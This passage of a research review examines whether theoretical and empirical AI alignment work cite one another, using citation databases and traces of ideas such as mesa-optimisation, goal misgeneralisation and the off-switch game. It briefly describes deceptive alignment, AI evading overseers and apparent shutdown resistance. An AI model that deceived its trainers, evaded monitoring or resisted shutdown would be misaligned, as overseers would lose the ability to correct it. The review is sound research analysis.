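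A simple way to separate the two explanations would be to compare foundations and applied papers within arXiv. If they were as far apart as foundations posts are from applied arXiv papers, style would not be the main cause. Kirchner and colleagues don't report this comparison. Erasing the source from the embeddings, as Fan and colleagues did, would be riskier here. Theory and forum publication are so closely associated that the adjustment would also remove some of the real difference between theory and experiment.

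### Evidence of a connection

In the same study, Kirchner and colleagues report that posts and papers tend to occupy different parts of the map, but that the transition between them is "fluent", with no clear break. The sentence about disconnection appears only in the forum version. The continuous transition makes it unlikely that the two literatures have nothing in common. But the transition could come partly from posts that announce or summarise papers, which would share the papers' wording even if no theorist read either.

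Older and newer texts also tend to occupy different areas of the map, and the team regarded foundations research as the historical origin of the field. Some of the distance between foundations and applied work may therefore reflect changes in vocabulary over time, such as those that came with language models. This would fit the hypothesis that the two areas share an origin but now have little contact, although a map of text similarity can't show who learned from whom.

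More evidence comes from a classifier that the team built to find missing papers. The number of arXiv papers in their collection fell sharply after 2019, and they suspected that they had missed recent work. They trained the classifier on the SPECTER embeddings to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that those papers cited. Given one paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher about 75 percent of the time. They then applied it to arXiv's artificial intelligence category and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a threshold they had chosen partly by inspection.

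When they redrew the map with these papers, the original clusters were still in distinct regions. But according to the forum version, the new papers seemed to fill some of the gaps between foundations and agent alignment. There is therefore a serious possibility that at least part of the original gap was due to missing papers, since the added papers outnumbered the original collection.

It is weaker evidence that theorists and experimenters work on common problems. A classifier with this accuracy will let in many papers that aren't about alignment, and a general paper on planning or game theory could easily fall between the two clusters. The team also didn't rerun k-means on the larger collection. One of the researchers acknowledged in the comments on the forum version that the clusters might look slightly different if they had.

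### Later attempts to map the field

No study from 2023 to 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison using both forum posts and papers. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the five clusters to organise its references, which shows that other researchers found them useful but doesn't test them.

Other studies have grouped different texts or looked for different divisions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which words appear together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. It found four clusters: human and social concerns, safe control of agents, machine-learning methods, and cybersecurity. None corresponds to agent foundations. But much foundations work never goes through peer review, so the lack of such a cluster may reflect the choice of papers more than the field itself.

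The largest of the later maps, moiri-gamboni's *AI Safety Landscape*, is a student's course project. It embedded 112,313 papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category and grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense areas. This avoids a weakness of k-means, which makes the analyst choose the number of clusters and puts every text in one. HDBSCAN found 153 clusters and left almost half the papers unassigned. The project lists the top 20 clusters by size and the top 20 by relevance to safety, and none of them is about agent foundations.

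This is weak evidence that foundations research has disappeared or merged with the rest. The project included no forum posts. It also missed safety papers that arXiv lists only under machine learning, an omission moiri-gamboni calls a major mistake. A language model rated each cluster's relevance to safety and gave 0.80 out of 1 to a cluster on diagnosing heart disease from electrical recordings.

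Two studies from 2026 group papers in other ways. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* divides 497 alignment papers into 206 technical and 291 sociotechnical ones, which puts theorems and experiments in the same group. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares AI safety with AI ethics. It measures how close each paper is to the average paper in the other field, and finds that safety papers have moved towards ethics over time. The researchers warn that some of the recent convergence may come from AI writing tools, which make papers sound more alike. The same measure, applied year by year to theory and experiment, could show whether the two are drifting apart, but it would face the same problem.

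Arb Research tried automated clustering for its 2025 review of research agendas, "but it wasn't very good", according to the review's *Methodology*, so the reviewers assigned papers to agendas by hand. They also asked an AI system to revise their categories from the bottom up, with similarly poor results, and were still considering methods based on embeddings. This suggests that the field has no structure so obvious that every algorithm would find it, but the reviewers don't describe a test of the 2022 clusters.

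Some of the data for a better test is available. *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has fields for each arXiv paper's full text, authors and bibliography. A researcher could use these to classify the arXiv papers as theory or experiment and count the citations between the two groups. Counting links between forum posts would take more effort, but without them the count would miss most of the foundations cluster.

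## What do large databases of AI safety papers show about citations?

Several teams have built large databases of AI safety papers, but none has published a count of citations between theoretical and empirical alignment research. The databases that include citation figures mostly give totals, which don't show who did the citing. The databases also differ greatly in how much agent foundations work they contain, mainly because their compilers chose papers in different ways.

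### Choosing papers by motive

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database in December 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They included papers that were directly motivated by concern about such AI and that substantively discussed how to make the outcome good. They left out papers that researchers would probably have written without that concern. Under these criteria, they generally included work on the foundations of decision theory and excluded work on the safety of self-driving cars.

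The database therefore includes agent foundations, which its compilers name in their definition of technical safety. But that category also includes robustness and other experimental topics, and the only other category covers subjects such as forecasting and governance. Anyone who wanted separate figures for theory and experiment would have to re-sort the papers by hand.

To find papers, Riedel and Deibel asked 17 organisations for lists of their research and searched the references of review articles. They aimed for complete coverage only of these organisations' formal publications from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items. The database also includes some 570 other items, such as older papers and blog posts, but its coverage of these is less complete.

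MIRI's published work was mostly theoretical, so comparing it with other organisations gives a rough idea of theory's place in the field. Riedel and Deibel name OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford as the largest producers of technical safety papers. MIRI is not among them. By 2020 it no longer published its research by default, and its only formal papers dated that year had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. One was "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper available since at least 2017. Citation totals varied so much between organisations that the compilers enlarged part of their charts to make the smaller totals visible.

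These totals can't show whether experimenters cite MIRI. They come from Google Scholar, and the database records neither the citing works nor their dates. If every citation to "Cheating Death in Damascus" came from a philosopher, MIRI's total would be the same. Riedel acknowledged a similar problem when a commenter suggested adding notable papers. He said a citation count wouldn't be enough to identify them, because he would need to know whether TAI safety papers in particular had cited them.

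The commenter, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, thought the rule about motive favoured certain organisations. The database included a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors at DeepMind, but not a paper with four times as many citations that Hendrycks had led that year without DeepMind. Riedel replied that Hendrycks's papers were borderline and that he would now probably exclude the DeepMind paper too, because researchers would have done such work without any concern about TAI.

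Steinhardt then imagined a group at MIRI that worked on verification (proving that a neural network will behave as required) but had little influence on other academics. He expected the rule to include the group's papers but exclude two real early papers that had started a productive line of research on the subject. Riedel agreed that this could happen, partly because MIRI would explain the connection to TAI, which would make it easier for a non-expert to see. He said he would exclude the imaginary MIRI papers as well, to be consistent.

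The rule favours researchers who write openly about powerful future AI, as agent foundations researchers usually do, and it removes some heavily cited experimental papers. As a result, theory probably looks like a larger part of the field, and experimental work looks less cited, than they would in a database organised by topic.

The figures also depend heavily on which formats are counted. The 17 organisations produced 73 technical safety papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. For all organisations, the number of papers fell from 92 to 82, but the total including blog posts and other web content rose from 125 in 2019 to 161 in 2020. Riedel and Deibel caution that a post is usually a smaller piece of research than a paper and that their selection of posts was haphazard.

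### Grouping papers by their citations

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) came closer to measuring links between papers. It used the Map of Science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which combines several large research databases, including arXiv. The map groups publications into clusters by their citations, so papers that cite one another tend to be in the same cluster. If theorists and experimenters often cited one another, some clusters should contain both kinds of work.

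Toner and Acharya looked for clusters of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which an AI system works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback). They first found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They read titles and kept 13 of these, then checked random samples of abstracts and kept the eight in which at least 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant.

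| Subject | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
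| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from human behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to train robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two rows have two estimates each because the figures in the main text and the appendix disagree. The 25-point gap for one cluster is well outside the stated 10-point margin of error, so the estimates for reward learning are not very reliable.

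None of the eight clusters is about agent foundations, but the search was unlikely to find one. The keywords included "corrigibility", "value learning" and "wireheading" (an AI tampering with its own reward), but nothing on decision theory or on agents that are part of the world they reason about. The 5 percent rule also makes a small literature harder to find. Suppose a cluster of 1,268 papers includes 50 on agent foundations, and only those 50 use a keyword. They make up 3.9 percent of the cluster, so the search would miss the cluster.

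During the search, Toner and Acharya noticed a cluster of 1,268 papers that contains more philosophical work on AI risk. They described it in an appendix, although fewer than half of its papers were about AI. They called it a "grab bag" of research on superintelligence, the future of AI and related subjects, with a small amount of technical safety work, and judged about 41 percent of it relevant. It seems the most likely place for agent foundations papers, but they don't say whether it contains any.

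The four most cited works in this cluster are Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 list of practical research problems. Although the list covers robustness and the difficulty of specifying goals, its citations group it with books about superintelligence rather than with the thousands of technical papers on those two problems.

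This fits the idea that theoretical and empirical safety research have common ancestors. The evidence is weak because a paper can have many links to other clusters, and Toner and Acharya don't report citations between clusters. They also used a version of the map from before August 2021, so their results don't cover research on recent language models.

The technical clusters aren't a good sample of prosaic alignment either. Toner and Acharya concluded that much of the reward-learning work had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The most cited paper in those clusters is a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. If papers in these clusters didn't cite agent foundations, part of the reason would be that many are robotics papers, which wouldn't be expected to cite it.

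### Counting papers at conferences

Two recent counts of conference papers include a category for agent foundations. One, from 2026, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 papers (4.2 percent) as AI safety and assigned 27 of those to agent foundations.

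The other count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 they classified as safety papers, 37 were about agent foundations. This count doesn't independently confirm the first, because the two cover some of the same conferences, use very similar categories and rely on models from the same family, DeepSeek.

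| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work too hard to check directly) | 164 | 113 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
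| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| All safety papers, including other topics | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Agent foundations makes up 1.2 percent of the first collection and 1.7 percent of the second. These figures are uncertain because a few misclassified papers can greatly change the size of a small category. If the language model had mislabeled 1 percent of the other safety papers from the three conferences as agent foundations, 23 of the 27 papers in that category would be errors.

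The figures for control and model organisms suggest that theory has more than a marginal place in the field. Control research asks how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers. Model organisms are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait so that they can study it. Both topics are experimental and clearly part of prosaic alignment, yet each has fewer papers than agent foundations in both counts. A collection of main-conference papers leaves out workshop papers, preprints, laboratory reports and forum posts, where much alignment research of every kind appears. A topic's absence from such a collection is therefore better evidence of where and in what form its researchers publish than of their influence.

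Neither count has a category for wide theory. Silva and Oduro have a heading for agent foundations and alignment theory, but agent foundations is the only topic under it. They also class learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, as general machine learning. A theorem about training that might interest alignment researchers could therefore not be counted as safety research.

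The published results of the two counts don't include figures on citations between topics, although the team behind the first suggests citation networks as future work. If experimenters cited safety papers from the three conferences without regard to topic, about one in 86 of those references would be to agent foundations, based on that topic's share of the papers. An analyst who checked 100 such references would still have a 31 percent chance of finding none to agent foundations, if each reference was chosen independently, so finding no citations to theory in a few reference lists would prove very little.

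The comparison is harder because three quarters of the 2,328 papers are from 2025 and 2026, and most have had little time to be cited.

### Definitions and search terms

A definition of AI safety can exclude agent foundations papers even if an index includes them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at CSET, defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects in real-world use. The subject must bear directly on this aim. ETO intended the definition to be broad. It covers robustness, bias, the specification of rewards and alignment with human values.

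But ETO's definition excludes research agendas. ETO also considers a paper less likely to qualify if its main contribution is "reframing a problem, defining questions for future research, or similarly abstract contributions". Soares and Fallenstein's founding agenda would be excluded as an agenda, and its main contribution is probably also too abstract. A paper that proposes a new definition of an agent that is part of its environment could also fail to qualify, although ETO doesn't mention agent foundations by name. A formal paper on how to specify rewards would be more likely to qualify.

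ETO applies the definition automatically. Its staff labelled a set of articles by hand, then wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication. They kept a rule only if at least 74 percent of the labels it assigned were correct. ETO used these rules to label a larger set, then trained a classifier on that set to label the AI articles in its corpus. A theoretical paper that doesn't use the vocabulary of deployed systems could therefore be missing even if a human reader would have included it.

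With this method, ETO found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Safety research as ETO defines it is therefore well cited, but these averages don't show who cites it. They also don't show whether theoretical work is cited, since adding 200 theoretical papers with no citations would lower the safety average only from 28 to 27.9.

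An earlier survey, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), had a similar gap. It counted papers published between 1985 and 2019 and listed in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, three general academic indexes. It searched for 11 topics, including value alignment, reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system), but not agent foundations. It counted the papers by year and topic but did not count citations between them.

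Their method favours subjects with distinctive names. They adjusted each search until about 90 percent of the results were relevant, and they dropped some topics, such as verifiability, because the searches returned too much unrelated material. Agent foundations would have the same problem, since "agent", "decision" and "abstraction" are common throughout computer science.

Juric and colleagues noted that their sources missed considerable interesting safety research that appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. They suggested that the low counts for reward hacking and interruptibility might be partly due to work going unpublished. They also thought that publishing outside journals and conferences made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. If so, some of the theoretical work missing from the databases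 could eventually lack influence because it didn't appear in those venues, but their paper counts can't be used to test this.

### Is there a direct count?

Two searches of arXiv found no study that counts citations between theoretical and empirical alignment papers. They would have missed any count published only on a forum or personal website.

The closest study is still Roytburg and Miller's analysis of co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They chose papers partly with a list of safety keywords that includes "corrigibility", "shutdown problem" and "mathematical guarantees" as well as "red teaming" and "jailbreaking". This puts theorists who study shutdown and experimenters who study jailbreaks in the same community, so the results can't show a divide between them.

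*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) wrongly credits Roytburg and Miller with finding "citation homophily", a tendency to cite one's own group. They deliberately measured co-authorship instead. The 2026 paper makes a conceptual argument about rival aims within alignment and, as its authors acknowledge, contains no citation analysis.

Two more studies show how the choice of papers can exclude theory before anyone examines citations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts from four "canonical" papers, which its authors chose by judgement and because each had more than 1,000 citations. All four report experiments on deep-learning systems. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes randomly sampling at least 30 alignment papers from four areas: learning from human feedback, red-teaming and safety evaluation, interpretability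 of networks' internal mechanisms, and robustness. These choices may suit the studies' purposes, but a citation count that used the same four areas would have no theoretical papers to compare with the experimental ones.

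## Which theoretical ideas do deep-learning papers cite, and what do they do with them?

In the cases below, deep-learning papers have taken questions and vocabulary from alignment theory more often than theorems. Each case traces a well-known theoretical idea through later papers, with each citation graded as a mention, test or use, the grades introduced earlier. The cases are hand-picked and favour ideas known to interest experimenters, so the mix of grades does not show how common each one is in the literature as a whole.

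### A network with a goal of its own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. MIRI supported the work, and Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher, was one of the five authors. The paper defines an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it to keep water in the bottle was, because the cap itself runs no search.

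Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its parameters, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the measure it improves the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its goal the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is a goal that happened to produce good results in training, not one that programmers specified.

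Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the doors are blue in a later maze that also contains other red objects, an agent with the second goal will go to a red object instead. It can still solve mazes but has the wrong goal. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned. In the most worrying version, deceptive alignment, the network understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to some other end.

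"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

The paper offers definitions and arguments, not theorems, and it concerns machine-learning systems rather than agents in general. Its links with agent foundations are therefore its funder, one of its authors and its interest in what an optimiser is. Its subject fits none of the four agendas in narrow theory.

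### What the experiments kept and dropped

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first demonstrated a failure like the one in the red-door example experimentally. They trained agents on simple video games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. The failure became much less common when they placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels.

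Langosco and colleagues took two of their other tests from posts on the Alignment Forum, so a database of formal papers would not include these links. Hubinger suggested the first, a maze in which a piece of cheese is always in the upper right corner during training. The second, Keys and Chests, came from M. Barnett's post "A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment". The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it needed only half of them.

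Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger's team and a 2019 work by Mikulik with perhaps the first explicit distinction between failures of capability and failures of goal. They formalised and demonstrated the distinction, so this citation counts as a test of the idea. But they left out the internal search that mesa-optimisation requires. An agent that had only learned to keep moving right would behave like theirs without searching for anything. They say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation and that their work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimisation.

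The same paper contains the only clear use of a formal idea about agency in these cases. Langosco and colleagues needed a way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that was merely malfunctioning. They took it from a mathematical definition of agency that Laurent Orseau and colleagues had published in 2018. The definition compares two explanations for a path τ that the system takes:

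p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first is the probability of the path if the system is an agent pursuing some goal R, averaged over possible goals. The second is the path's probability if the system is a "device" following a fixed policy d, averaged over possible policies. Both averages are weighted by η, the plausibility of each goal or policy beforehand. If the reward is low but the agent explanation fits better, the system is misgeneralising its goal.

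The team checked the definition on paths in a small grid. The calculation gave a 99.99 percent probability of agency for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and about 7 percent for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. If the 2018 definition turned out to be faulty, this part of the paper would have to change but the CoinRun results would not. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and the team didn't apply it to the games. Orseau himself joined the project and ran the grid experiment.

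### How "inner alignment" changed its meaning

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), all at DeepMind, widened the idea again in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They dropped the requirement of reinforcement learning and what they call the "structural assumptions" of Hubinger and colleagues. In their definition, a system has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there can count as performing some task well, even if it doesn't represent the goal internally or search for ways to achieve it.

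This allowed them to include language models trained without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the model had to ask the user for the values of two unknown variables to evaluate an arithmetic expression. When the researchers gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering. They also found examples in systems that nobody had designed to fail. One agent had learned to follow an expert partner through a series of locations. It kept following when the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that chose the wrong order, even though it could observe its own penalties.

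Shah and colleagues kept the phrase "inner misalignment" but changed its meaning. Hubinger and colleagues used it for a gap between the base objective and the objective that the network uses internally, whereas Shah and colleagues used it for a gap between the scoring function used in training and the objective that best describes the system's behaviour. Hubinger's team called this broader gap the "reward-result gap", a term they took from a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues.

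The two teams also disagree about how the main concepts are related. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimisation as a type of goal misgeneralisation, while Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct. In the original framework, a mesa-optimiser can have the right goal, in which case nothing has misgeneralised. An experiment that demonstrates inner misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense is therefore not evidence that a network contains a mesa-optimiser.

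Later experimenters could start from the 2022 definitions without returning to the theory. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use the sequence of goals an agent had learned to predict which goals it would pursue in new surroundings. They trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested each with 276 pairs of objects. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young take their definition of goal misgeneralisation from the two earlier experimental papers. They only mention Hubinger and colleagues, citing them alongside other works on the safety of powerful AI.

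The experiments have also led to new theory. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) combines proofs with further tests, including a version of Keys and Chests. Regret is how much less reward a policy gets than the best possible policy, and the minimax approach minimises the worst expected regret. The paper argues in an appendix that this approach is necessary to prevent misgeneralisation under every possible change of environment. This result is about training, so it belongs to wide theory at most.

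### Looking for the optimiser inside

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, returned to what happens inside the network by proposing the concept of internally represented goals. It covers both explicitly learned models of reward and less explicit representations that play a similar role, so it is looser than a mesa-objective but still concerns more than behaviour.

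Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked directly for an optimiser in a network that had learned to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planning procedure, but 59 of its 96 internal channels held planned routes for the player and the boxes. The network extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and abandons routes that run into obstacles.

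To test whether the network relied on these plans, the team erased what the 59 planning channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of planning channels doesn't explain the difference. The researchers could also change the network's next move by editing the planning channels. Editing the ones for box movements worked 86 percent of the time.

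Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are mesa-optimisers that behave as agents. The evidence for internal planning is strong, but it is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, which the original definition also requires. The team interprets the strength of a channel's activation as a learned estimate of value, but acknowledges that this strength doesn't track the reward as a standard value estimate would. The network prefers short routes because a short route connects a box to its target first, not because it stores a higher score for them. A sceptic could describe the network as a planner whose goal is implicit in how it plans.

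The experiment also provides little evidence about danger. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, and the planned routes don't encode this penalty, but the researchers call the difference benign. Even so, their experiment tests the idea they cite from Hubinger and colleagues more closely than either of the 2022 papers does, because they examined internal structure instead of inferring a goal from behaviour.

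### Corrigibility and the off switch

Soares and colleagues introduced corrigibility as a formal problem in 2015. They wanted an agent that would shut down when someone pressed a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. They examined several ways of writing such an agent's goals and found that none met all their requirements.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a simpler model of the shutdown problem. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to allow the action. Suppose the action is worth U to the person and being switched off is worth 0. The robot wants what is best for the person but may be unsure of U. A rational person will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. The advantage of waiting is therefore

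Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that U is 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 6, so Δ is 4. If the robot is certain that U is 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and it has nothing to gain by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should build agents that are uncertain about their own goals.

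Other formal work builds directly on the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series, removes the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. Its main theorem shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and deferring to tasks with many steps, and its appendix recovers the original game as a special case. In this newer model, the AI defers because of the rewards it learns from, rather than because it is uncertain about what the person wants, as in the original.

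Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, come closer to experimental work. In their version, the person sends the AI a message about their preferences and may reason imperfectly. Using real machine-learning models, they re-prove earlier results and find that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. This tests the earlier results rather than using them, since the new proof doesn't depend on the old one.

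The deep-learning experiments in the first trace make much less use of corrigibility. Langosco and colleagues only mention it, citing both Soares's team and the off-switch game in a single sentence as sources for the worry that a misaligned system might stop its operators from shutting it down. Experimenters do study shutdown itself; Arb Research lists a DeepMind study by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda on whether apparent shutdown resistance comes from self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. But this trace doesn't cover the reference lists of such studies, so it can't show whether they cite the theory. It also doesn't cover experiments that train agents to accept shutdown, where a theoretical result about shutdown would be easiest to apply. The lack of a use in this trace is therefore weak evidence that experimenters don't use the theory.

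### Coherent preferences and Newcomb's problem

Expected utility theory describes what it means for choices to be consistent. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms behaves as if it gave every outcome a numerical utility and chose the option with the highest average utility. If outcome A has a utility of 10 and outcome B has a utility of 0, a gamble with equal chances of each has an average utility of 5, so the agent should prefer it to a sure outcome with a utility of 4. Alignment theorists have used results of this kind to argue that advanced AI may come to act as if it were maximising a utility function.

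In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether expected utility theory describes the preferences of language models. They collected a model's choices between many scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could account for them, and whether the model valued gambles at the average utility of their outcomes. More capable models appeared to have more coherent preferences. Testing the theory isn't necessarily a link with agent foundations. The paper's introduction cites work by Dan Hendrycks and by Evans and colleagues, not by MIRI, for the speculation that AIs might form goals of their own.

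Brown and Young ran a similar test on their maze agents. They gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B was σ(score A − score B), where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Under this model, an agent that chooses A over B and B over C 73 percent of the time each will choose A over C 88 percent of the time. The model cannot describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For pairs of objects not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73 percent of the time.

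Brown and Young cite von Neumann and Morgenstern for this notion of coherence, which they call a probabilistic analogue of the classical requirement. They cite *Utility Engineering* as another attempt to infer the values of AI systems. But an agent can make coherent choices without reasoning about utility. In Brown and Young's explanation, training on one object makes an agent value others according to how much they look like that object to the network, so an agent that just liked things resembling its old goal would pass the test.

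Language-model research has drawn on decision theory in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, players who take only the closed box win $990,000 on average, and those who take both win $11,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore recommend taking only the closed box. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box and the open box adds $1,000.

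In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and tested a range of language models on them. Some questions have an agreed answer and measure whether a model can follow the reasoning. For others, the answer depends on the choice of decision theory, so they measure which theory a model's answers fit. More capable models tended to give answers that fit evidential decision theory. MIRI researchers have worked on these problems, but Newcomb's problem is also a topic in academic philosophy, just as expected utility is in economics. Experimenters who test either idea therefore share a subject with agent foundations researchers but do not necessarily draw on their work.

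### Logical induction and embedded agency

*Logical Induction* (2016), a MIRI paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, would be an obvious source if deep-learning papers used theorems from agent foundations. It describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as the market price of a contract that pays out if the statement is true. Roughly, the prices are good if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm meeting this standard learns patterns in mathematical truths, often long before it has the resources to check them, and comes to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

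Other theorists do use this result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes it as "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" and uses its formal definition to discuss markets in statements that nobody can ever settle.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, has a similar readership in these cases. It concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter study this problem for AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with planning for reward. Researchers had often claimed that AIXI fails when it is part of its environment. Wyeth and Hutter state several of these failures formally and try to prove that they occur, focusing on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

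Among the deep-learning papers traced above, only the one by Langosco and colleagues is known to cite *Embedded Agency*. Its closing discussion lists formalising embedded agents as a question for future work. None of these papers relies on a result from *Embedded Agency* or *Logical Induction*. A paper that does may still exist, because nobody has systematically checked the papers that cite either work.

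### The graded citations

The table covers the experimental papers and Benavoli and colleagues' study, which applies machine-learning models to a formal problem. It leaves out theorists' citations of one another.

| Citing paper | Theoretical source | What the paper does with it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Hubinger and colleagues | Formalise and demonstrate the difference between failures of capability and of goal, without internal search | Test |
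| Langosco and colleagues | Orseau and colleagues' definition of agency | Build their formal definition on it and check it in a small grid | Use |
| Langosco and colleagues | Soares and colleagues on corrigibility; the off-switch game | Cite as examples of a danger | Mention |
| Langosco and colleagues | *Embedded Agency* | Suggest as a subject for future work | Mention |
| Shah and colleagues | Hubinger and colleagues | Redefine the problem by behaviour and find new examples | Test |
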